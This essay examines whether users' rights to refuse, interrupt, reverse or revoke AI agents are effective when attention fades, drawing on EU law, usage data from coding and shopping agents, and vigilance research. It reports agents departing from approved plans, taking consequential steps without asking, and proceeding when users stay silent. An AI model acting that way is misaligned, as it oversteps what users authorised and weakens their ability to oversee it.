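# Does a right to override an AI agent mean anything once users stop paying attention?

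## What an override right is and what using it requires

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. People who use agents usually keep an override right, which is a formal power to refuse, stop, correct or reverse what the agent does. Developers build this power into their products as a safeguard, and lawmakers have begun to require it for some systems. Whether it protects anyone depends on whether the user is paying attention when something goes wrong, and people mostly hand tasks to agents so they can do something else.

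Suppose the owner of a small firm has connected an agent to her email and the company's payment account. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and prepares the transfers. Before each transfer it shows her an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. She can also stop the agent at any time. A forged message arrives in a regular supplier's name, giving new bank details. The agent updates its records and prepares a payment of €8,400, and the prompt shows the amount, the supplier's name and the new account number. She has allowed about two hundred prompts since the spring, all of them harmless. While on the phone, she clicks "allow" without reading this one, and three weeks later the real supplier asks where the money is.

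Nobody infringed the owner's override right, but she lacked an effective override, meaning one that a person actually makes, on the right action, early enough to prevent or undo the harm. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an analysis of the software that surrounds agents, holds that a human in the loop is not a meaningful control if that person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequence. That is correct, but the invoice case shows that the test is still too weak, because the owner had the right evidence on her screen before the money moved.

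### Four powers under one name

"Override" covers at least four different powers, and the owner held all of them.

She could refuse before the agent acts. At an approval prompt, refusing takes a few seconds of attention at a moment the agent picks, and she can't be too late because the agent waits for her answer. She could also have set a rule, such as blocking every payment to an account less than a month old. A rule takes more thought, but only once, before the work begins, and it stops only the problems she foresaw. The opposite of such a rule is a standing permission, a setting that lets the agent take a whole class of actions without asking again. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers supervise coding agents, found a good deal of oversight at this early stage, first in the settings and instructions developers write before giving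 the agent any task, and then in the plans they work out with the agent before it starts.

Interrupting is the power most people picture, and it requires the most from them. The user has to be watching, or happen to glance over, between the start of an action and its consequence. Even a prompt interruption doesn't determine what happens to work in progress. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that a system might abort at once or finish the current step, and that its designers also need a safe way to roll back what it has just completed. If an agent has sent seventeen of forty emails when the user hits stop, stopping it affects only the remaining twenty-three.

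Reversing an action afterwards is easier to fit into a working week. The owner could check the account every Friday and undo what looked wrong. But she would still have to find the bad payment among the good ones while the bank can still recall it, and she couldn't take back a message that the recipient had already read. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks and emergency kill switches may fail for agents that take consequential and irreversible actions, or that work at superhuman speed and scale.

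Finally, she could withdraw the agent's authority by revoking its access to the payment account or removing it altogether. This would not recover the €8,400, but it would prevent the next loss. The user doesn't have to watch each action, only to decide occasionally whether the agent should keep its access. She does have to know which passwords the agent holds, which jobs it has scheduled, and which other agents it has set to work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, observes that many actors share control over agents, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

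A person may be much better placed to use one of these powers than another. Someone who reads their bank statement every Friday has a fair chance of reversing a payment but almost no chance of interrupting one. The claim that "the user can always override the agent" therefore means little unless we know which power it refers to and when the user will be looking.

### Two legal versions

The best-known legal version is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, which the Act defines partly by a list of uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, and partly by product-safety laws in Annex I. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page places duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight to understand its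 capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and decide to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state, and to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. In human-factors research, that term includes both following a system's advice and taking the absence of a warning as good news, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

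Most of this wording concerns what an overseer can do. Article 14 does open with a broader requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, and a strict regulator could use that word to require more. But the clause closest to the invoice case requires only awareness of a bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This is a strong objection, because the owner might have known that people tend to approve things without checking and still have been on the phone.

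Article 14 does not yet bind providers. The duties for the Annex III uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also set 2 August 2028 as the new date for products under Annex I. The reasons given in its recitals are delays in preparing technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk duties only if their designs change significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

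The other version of the right is older and belongs to the person a decision is about, such as a loan applicant whom a scoring system has turned down. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where such a decision rests on a contract or explicit consent, Article 22(3) requires the organisation in charge to safeguard at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", the right to give one's point of view and the right "to contest the decision". The applicant doesn't need to be vigilant to notice the harm, because a refusal letter tells her about it. But the employee who reviews her case may not pay attention, and regulators and courts have had to ask whether that employee's involvement is real.

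Article 22 still has its original wording, but the European Commission has proposed changing it in a separate package on data law. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, noted in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a leaked compromise text from the member states appeared to have dropped that change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the member states had settled their position and were about to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

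Neither provision helps the owner of the small firm much, because her invoice agent is probably not a high-risk system and no machine has made a decision about her. Her right to override the agent comes from the product she bought.

### Five steps, each of which can fail

To stop the forged payment, the owner had to get through five steps in order. She had to attend to the prompt. She had to detect that something in it was out of the ordinary, here the account number. She had to understand what a new number under a familiar name might mean. She had to decide to object, although objecting meant a delay and perhaps an awkward call to the supplier. And she had to act in time. Written as a formula, with the vertical bar standing for "given that she got through the steps before":

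P(effective override) = P(attend) × P(detect | attend) × P(understand | …) × P(object | …) × P(act in time | …)

Engineers have long broken human interventions down in much this way. A research team assembled by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the psychological literature relevant to power-plant crews and sorted the crews' work into detecting and noticing, understanding, decision-making, action and teamwork. The agency's current general method for estimating human error, set out in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, keeps nearly the same functions and treats time separately, by comparing the time the crew has with the time it needs. Attention deserves its own step for agents because an agent's user may be asleep, whereas a control-room crew is on shift in front of the panel.

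To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the owner actually looks at half of her prompts. When she looks at a bad one, she notices something odd 40% of the time. When she notices, she understands what it means 80% of the time, and when she understands, she objects 70% of the time. The agent waits for her answer, so her objection always comes in time. The probability that she stops a harmful payment is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 ≈ 0.11, or about one in nine.

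A better stop button would not change that figure, because the last factor is already 1. If the button were slow and the last factor only 0.5, fixing it would double the result from just under 0.06 to 0.11, which is well worth doing. But with 0.5 for attending and 0.4 for detecting, the result can't exceed their product, 0.2, even for a user who understands everything she notices, always objects and can stop the agent instantly. Raising those two factors to 0.9 and 0.8 would increase the result from 0.11 to 0.40 with the same button and the same judgment.

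A death on an escalator shows that a working stop button does not guarantee anyone will use it. Perez recounts that Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Anyone was allowed to press the marked stop button beside them, but nobody did until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later. Not everyone had failed to notice him, since two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on. They saw that he was in trouble, but either did not understand what would help or did not do it.

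The last step still matters, and for agents it often works badly. Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he retained, roughly eighty percent involved no stop. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while for informational and economic harms the legal or institutional authority was mostly missing. Better stopping mechanisms would therefore bring real gains. However, the coding sorted absent stops by missing authority and missing capacity, which leaves little room for someone like the owner, who had both but wasn't paying attention.

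The formula counts only harmful actions, so a user who refused every prompt would score close to 1 and have a useless agent. An assessment also has to count mistaken refusals. The formula also covers only one chance to catch a bad payment, when there may be several, such as the prompt and then the Friday check. If each check caught 11% of bad payments independently of the other, the two together would catch 21%. They are unlikely to be independent, because a user who skims the prompt will probably skim the statement too, and she may do so because she remembers approving everything on it.

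### What plants, cockpits and cars have to do with agents

Researchers were studying this kind of work decades before language models existed. They call it supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop at the US National Research Council, defines it as one or more operators setting the initial conditions for a computer, monitoring it, adjusting it now and then and receiving information from it, while the computer "itself closes a control loop". This means the computer senses the state of the world, acts on it and senses the result without going through the person. The report's examples were power plants, propulsion systems, modern aircraft and military command systems. Sheridan and Hennessy took the key feature to be an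 intelligent computer between the operator and the process, "akin to a knowledgeable human staff member", a description that would also fit an AI agent today. They also worried that government and industry would adopt such systems "whether or not the art and science of design are ready".

A later text by Sheridan, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In the invoice case, the owner planned the work, instructed the agent, was supposed to monitor it, and would have had to diagnose the forgery before she could intervene. This research measured human abilities, such as how long people can watch for something rare and how they interpret a display when they have not been following events. The owner relies on the same attention and memory at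 her screen as an operator does at a panel. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws the same connection and traces it to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

The comparison is imperfect. Agents generate intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review them, as Mitchell and colleagues note, whereas much of what happens in a power plant unfolds over minutes or hours. Unlike an aircraft in flight, though, an agent can usually wait. An approval prompt, for example, holds a payment for as long as the user likes. Findings about whether people notice problems should therefore apply to agents better than findings about reaction time, at least for agents that ask before they act.

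Another difference is that agents take on open-ended tasks. The designers of a plant can list many of its failures in advance and give each one an alarm and a procedure. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can write such a list for an agent, since its appeal is that it can work out how to do tasks its makers did not specify. The user has to recognize a bad action without an agreed description of one, which makes detecting and understanding problems harder than in a control room.

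The most far-reaching difference is that the supervisor is also the customer. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation designates particular people, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. They say an overseer needs both the understanding to see when to act and the control to do so, and warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. An airline gives its pilots the role, training and control they need, and pays them to watch. Nobody designated or trained the owner of the small firm, and she pays for the agent so that she can stop watching invoices. The more time she spends checking it, the less time it saves her. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the same point about the market as a whole: even where effective oversight is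 possible, its cost can undermine the main reason for deploying an agent, which is that it works on its own.

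## How users come to stop watching their agents

The fullest records of how people balance checking an agent against saving time come from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits a programmer's files and runs commands on her computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main figures from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval, without approving each step, in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

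### Watching less, or watching differently

Anthropic interprets the rise in auto-approval as a change of strategy, in which new users approve every step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The rise also looks like declining attention, with people starting out careful and switching the prompts off after nothing bad happens.

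Under simple assumptions, the change of strategy would require users to interrupt far more often in auto-approved sessions than in others. Suppose that experience changes how often people choose auto-approval but not how often they interrupt within each kind of session, and that all sessions have the same number of turns. For the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9% while auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9). Someone who lets an agent work without approving each action may well stop it every fifth turn. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show whether people do this.

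Interruptions are weak evidence that anyone is watching for harm. In The Decoder's breakdown, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these interruptions were ordinary steering. To know how often users override an agent effectively, we would also need to count the harmful actions they didn't stop.

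The change of strategy also means that users interrupt actions instead of refusing them, which works only if they are looking at the right moment. That is realistic for the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch scrolling text for that long. Among developers who reach Anthropic's models through its programming interface, 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

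It is also unclear how much individual users change, if at all. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and warier users may have left before then. Anthropic's text, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), attributes the gradual shift to "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from users who always wanted to give the agent more independence and eventually found the setting.

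Handing over more work can also be a sign of competence. In research from June 2026, Anthropic found that the more expertise users had in a session's subject, the more work Claude did per instruction and the more often the session succeeded, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. The change of strategy probably describes what many skilled programmers do on short turns. It is a much less convincing explanation for long turns, or for people who couldn't recognise a bad command.

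### Prompts and plans

Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) argues for replacing most approval prompts with a separate model that reviews the agent's actions and allows or blocks them. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own that users approve prompts without reading them. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer who refused only harmful prompts would approve 99.9%. A user who approves 97% refuses thirty in a thousand, at most one of which is harmful, so she could be catching every harmful action or none. Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign of reflexive clicking, but its better evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught only about one in seven planted dangerous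 commands.

Claude Code's users are willing to say no, as their responses to plans show. If they were lazy or trusted the agent blindly, they would approve most plans as well as most permission prompts. But a plan is easier to assess and reject. It comes once, before the work starts, and describes in ordinary language something the user knows best, which is what she wants. She can object in a sentence. A permission prompt may be the fortieth that day. It interrupts her while she is doing something else to show her a command whose effects she may not be able to judge, and refusing it delays work she is waiting for.

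However, a 39% rejection rate doesn't mean that people are good at finding dangers in plans. Many rejections must be matters of taste, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. In 11.5% of these cases, the agent departed from the expected course of work, often from a plan it had agreed on with the user. One user complained, in the paper's paraphrase, of approving a plan and then watching the agent quietly do something else. Even so, reviewing plans is a better use of scarce attention than reviewing commands.

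Many programmers have stopped seeing most approval prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. The breadth of these permissions is the most worrying finding. 5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter executes whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or uploads passwords, so a rule that allows every Python command allows nearly everything, though the programmer who writes it may think she has approved a routine step.

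In addition, 62% of users had at some point switched all prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. This makes the 97% approval rate look worse, because it covers only the prompts that still appear. Many users have already exempted their routine commands, so the remaining prompts ought to include a larger share of unusual requests, which deserve more refusals.

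An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a commentary on that figure and the February study, calls the picture "more nuanced than a simple 'nobody reviews anything' narrative". That seems right, given the plans. But users can now stop approving commands without choosing to. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have started with the automated reviewer on, unless the user or an administrator has set another default. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those subscriptions.

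### Agents that shop and send email

Programmers are at least professionals looking at their own work, whereas OpenAI's dots are personal assistants for everyone else. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get dots, and promised that they "find ways to help before you ask". A dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes the wider release as a move against Meta's competing assistant.

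OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system that dots use (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026), again with the user's approval, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款*, 2026). The same article describes a new activity view that lists what a dot is doing, has finished and is monitoring in the background, and lets the user delete tasks.

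These safeguards mostly help with the first of the five steps. A fingerprint proves that the user was holding the phone, but she may not have read the total, and people give their fingerprints many times a day just to unlock the screen. An assistant that starts tasks by itself also makes the third step, understanding, harder. A user who asked for a kettle knows roughly what it should cost and where it should go. If her dot finds a refund she wasn't looking for, she has no such expectations and has to work out what the request is about before she can judge it.

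Outside purchases, users can often choose how much an agent asks. For apps that a user connects to ChatGPT, such as an email account, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings:

| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read, and make changes that count as low-risk |
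| Allow all actions | Everything the app supports |

Actions that may need extra review include sending an email, deleting a file, changing who has access to something and buying things. The last setting is missing from the standard account-wide menu, though a user may find it for a single app or account. Users can also grant standing permission from the approval prompt, which for some personal accounts includes an "Always allow" button next to the one that allows the action once. OpenAI withholds the button for actions that need additional safety review, but where it appears, people face a lasting decision when they most want the interruption to end. Changing the setting back later does not disconnect the app or revoke its existing access, so a user has to do that separately to withdraw the agent's authority.

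OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page on an agent that operates websites, describes a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise on certain sites, and says it remains important to monitor the agent everywhere. But the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry notes that the agent can in some cases go ahead when the user doesn't respond to a request for feedback, which in effect treats inattention as approval.

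Agents don't yet perform well enough to justify inattention. 凤凰网 cites a TechCrunch report on ShellBench, a benchmark built from more than ten million real interactions with everyday agents, on which even the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time, though most failed tasks do no damage. Companies nevertheless already expect users to confirm fewer actions over time. Steele writes that OpenAI wants its agents to have more control eventually. Forestell, a Visa executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company expects people to approve most agent purchases at first, then invited readers to "imagine you do that a thousand times".

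### When a check is worth making

After a thousand uneventful approvals, it may be quite reasonable to stop. A check pays only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that checking it leads to a successful override, L the loss this would avoid and c the cost of the check. Take an agent that makes a harmful purchase once in a thousand times, a user who catches half of the bad ones when she looks, and a loss of $500. The check is worth 1/1000 × 0.5 × $500 = $0.25. If her time is worth $60 an hour, 20 seconds of it cost $0.33, so she loses money by checking. Anything over 15 seconds is too long. If the possible loss is $50,000, the same check is worth $25 and she could reasonably spend 25 minutes on it.

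The user can't tell a high-stakes prompt from a low-stakes one without reading it. Suppose that in a thousand prompts, 999 put $500 at risk and one puts $50,000 at risk. Checking all of them costs about $333 and saves about $275 on average, so she does better to ignore them all, including the one where 33 cents' worth of attention would have prevented an expected loss of $25. If that prompt were reliably marked, her best policy would be to check it and ignore the rest, even if she were no more diligent than before.

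The owner of the small firm in the forged-invoice example had no such excuse, since the amount was on the screen. With the figures from the earlier illustration, her chance of objecting successfully once she looked was 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.22. If one payment in a thousand was fraudulent, checking an €8,400 payment was worth about €1.88, or nearly two minutes of her time at €60 an hour, but she spent no time on it.

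The rule also explains why a user's choice can be sensible for her and bad for others, since her L includes only the loss she would bear. If an agent emails a client's medical records to the wrong address, most of the harm falls on the client. Card protections have a similar effect on a smaller scale. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the user's right to dispute eligible charges, which benefits her but also gives her less reason to check the total.

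Users who stop checking an agent can still lose less money if the agent is reliable enough. Suppose one agent makes a $500 mistake once in a hundred actions and another makes the same mistake once in a thousand. A user checks every action of the first agent and catches half the mistakes, so over a thousand actions five get through and she loses $2,500. She never checks the second agent and loses $500 over the same number of actions. She has given up her override in practice, but she is $2,000 better off and has saved more than five hours. The smaller loss comes entirely from the agent's reliability, and she can easily lose that benefit. If she gives the second agent five times as many actions, she loses $2,500 again, and a mistake on a single task with $50,000 at stake could cost far more.

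Some of Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because it excludes unflagged sessions.

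The reasoning is weakest for fraud. It treats the risk p as a fact about the agent, but a thief who learns that people approve payments without reading them will send more forged invoices. Users who stop checking because the risk is small can therefore increase it.

### What a clean record teaches

Users don't know p, so they estimate it from their own experience, which is very weak evidence when harms are rare. The owner had allowed about two hundred prompts, all harmless. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, she would have had only a 13% chance of seeing none, so she could fairly conclude that the agent didn't fail that often. But the chance was 82% at one in a thousand and 98% at one in ten thousand. She could hardly tell the two lower rates apart, although a check is worth ten times as much at one in a thousand as at one in ten thousand.

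She might also have missed failures that did occur. Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users short descriptions of agent failures and asked how serious each would be and how easy to notice. Participants rated the kinds of failure they considered more severe as harder to notice. People who had already encountered a failure rated it easier to notice than those who had not. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they were judging written descriptions, so the ratings don't measure what anyone would catch. If the ratings are right, though, d is lowest where L is highest, and users will form their impression of an agent mainly from its minor and obvious mistakes.

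Users also fail to recall some of the failures they have experienced. When first asked to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of the kind under study. Of those who later judged a scenario about excessive flattery or apology, 81% said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often participants recalled a kind of failure had essentially no correlation with how many recognised it from a description.

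Calculation, even from bad data, probably doesn't fully explain why users stop watching. People also habituate, which means they respond less to a repeated signal when nothing follows from it. Anthropic calls the result for its own product "approval fatigue". A user who merely calculates would still read a prompt that had €8,400 on it, but a habituated user clicks before she takes in the number, because she has come to respond to the shape of the prompt. Habituation therefore describes the owner on the phone better. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that the habit is limited to one kind of request, although users would presumably habituate to plans too if an agent asked them to approve forty a day.

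Every needless prompt strengthens the habit of clicking through, but the Reddit posts contain more complaints about missing prompts than about needless ones. Mittal and colleagues counted 276 complaints about agents that took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 about agents that asked when they should have carried on. People post about what upsets them, so these counts don't measure how often either thing happens. But they do suggest that users who click through ordinary prompts still expect the agent to ask before it does something serious.

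## Why watching for rare failures gets worse with time

People who keep watching and want to do it well also miss more as time passes. The Royal Air Force discovered this during the Second World War, when its radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews and similar teams, reports that the operators had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but noticed fewer blips the longer they were on watch. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

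### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's observers sat in front of a blank clock face. A black pointer moved 0.3 inch around it every second, according to *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories. Occasionally the pointer moved 0.6 inch instead, and the observer had to press a key. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 of these double jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so roughly one movement in 100 or 150 was a signal. Some observers did this for two hours without a break.

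The observers' accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, in which people become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. In later experiments, the decline was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it occurring in the first 15.

The size of the decline depends on the signal. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that for stationary signals, such as a spot of light, the loss was small, came quickly and was over by about 35 minutes. Moving signals like Mackworth's produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He thought the evidence was poor because hardly any experimenters had established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began, and many averaged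 their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

Mackworth found that observers recovered fully if they took a half-hour break after the first half-hour. Others had a telephone beside them and knew that a message might come. Waiting for it made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when it came after an hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The vigilance decrement*. They report that feedback on performance also helped, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

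Shalev's account complicates that last point, because the telephone message itself encouraged the observers to try harder. In another version of the experiment, observers also watched a display of an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth's team briefed them in advance to be on high alert when it did and to expect more signals, but they did no better. The experiment can't separate the effect of the encouragement from that of the ringing telephone, but it suggests that an interruption at the right moment works better than an earlier warning. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias looks more like the briefing than the telephone call.

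The best recent evidence on feedback comes from *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026). In the study, 595 students did a nine-minute task in which a character flashed up about once a second, and they had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Everyone got a ten-second pause after each block of 90 characters, and half the students also saw their accuracy for that block. The students' ability to tell zeros from the other characters, in the units explained below, fell by 0.17 per block without that score and by only 0.03 with it. Both groups had the same rest, so rest can't explain the difference. The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that watching uses up a store of mental energy, since seeing a percentage shouldn't refill it.

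An agent's user rarely gets such a score, because nobody knows which harmful actions she missed unless someone has planted known errors to see whether she catches them.

### Seeing a signal and reporting it

Signal detection theory separates two reasons an observer may miss a signal. She may be unable to tell it from the background, or she may notice something but not be sure enough to report it.

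The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a signal. The amount varies by chance, so a harmless event sometimes looks suspicious and a real signal sometimes looks ordinary. A graph of how often each amount of evidence occurs has two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless events and, further to the right, one for signals. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the observer needs before she reports a signal, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A signal that exceeds the criterion is a hit, and a harmless event that exceeds it is a false alarm. If the curves have the same width, then

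hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)  and  false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Researchers run this backwards. They count hits and false alarms, convert each rate into standard deviations with the inverse function z, and obtain d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms) and c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

Take an observer who starts her watch with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0, and compare three ways in which she might get worse:

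| | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch (d′ = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 16% |
| She demands more evidence (c rises to 1) | 50% | 2% |
| She sees less well (d′ falls to 1) | 69% | 31% |
| Her attention lapses 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

When the observer demands more evidence before reporting a signal, she misses half the signals even though she sees as well as before. She also raises far fewer false alarms, so a manager who counted only false alarms would think she had improved. When she sees less well, false alarms go up. When her attention lapses, she reports nothing, so hits and false alarms fall by the same proportion.

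The right fix depends on which of these is happening. Suppose the owner of the small firm lets through half of all forged payments. If she notices the unfamiliar account number but assumes it is probably fine, an easy way to query a payment would help. If she can't remember the old number, she needs to see it beside the new one. If she isn't looking, neither change will help.

### What actually declines

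In 1963 two pairs of researchers applied the theory to long watches and reached opposite conclusions. Klein and Feltmate recount that Broadbent and Gregory, using lights and sounds, found that observers raised their criterion for reporting a signal while their sensitivity stayed the same. Hits did not fall in that study, so there was no decline to explain, but they again found no loss of sensitivity in 1965. J. F. Mackworth and Taylor asked observers to catch brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that sensitivity did fall, even when observers had to choose an answer every time, so reluctance to report couldn't be the cause.

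The tasks differed in pace. Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. By the late 1970s Parasuraman had turned this difference into a rule that sensitivity falls only if events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many where the rule implied it would not.

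Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in 2016 that many of these losses were artefacts of how sensitivity is calculated. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), a higher criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but if there are already almost no false alarms, they can't fall much further, and the result looks like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an observer's true sensitivity stays at 3.5 while her criterion rises from 0.5 to 1.25. Her hits fall from 89% to 69% and her false alarms from 1.2% to 0.1%. In a block with 75 harmless events, that means about one false alarm at first and then none. The formula can't handle a rate of zero, so researchers substitute a small number. Robison and colleagues use 1%, which would make her measured sensitivity drop from about 3.5 to 2.8 even though her true sensitivity stayed the same.

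Thomson and his colleagues supported this with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the stream also included names of animals without four legs, which led to false alarms. When the researchers counted every response, sensitivity seemed to fall. When they compared only the four-legged animals with the other animals, sensitivity held steady and only the criterion changed.

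Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring sensitivity and bias in vigilance tasks. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's team ignored large parts of the literature. That is a fair complaint about how broadly the conclusion applies, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem in studies with hardly any false alarms.

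A newer method avoids much of the difficulty by varying how strong the signals are. Researchers plot the share of events an observer reports at each signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve towards stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top, because someone who isn't attending misses even unmistakable signals. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared curves from the first and last blocks of a task for 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes.

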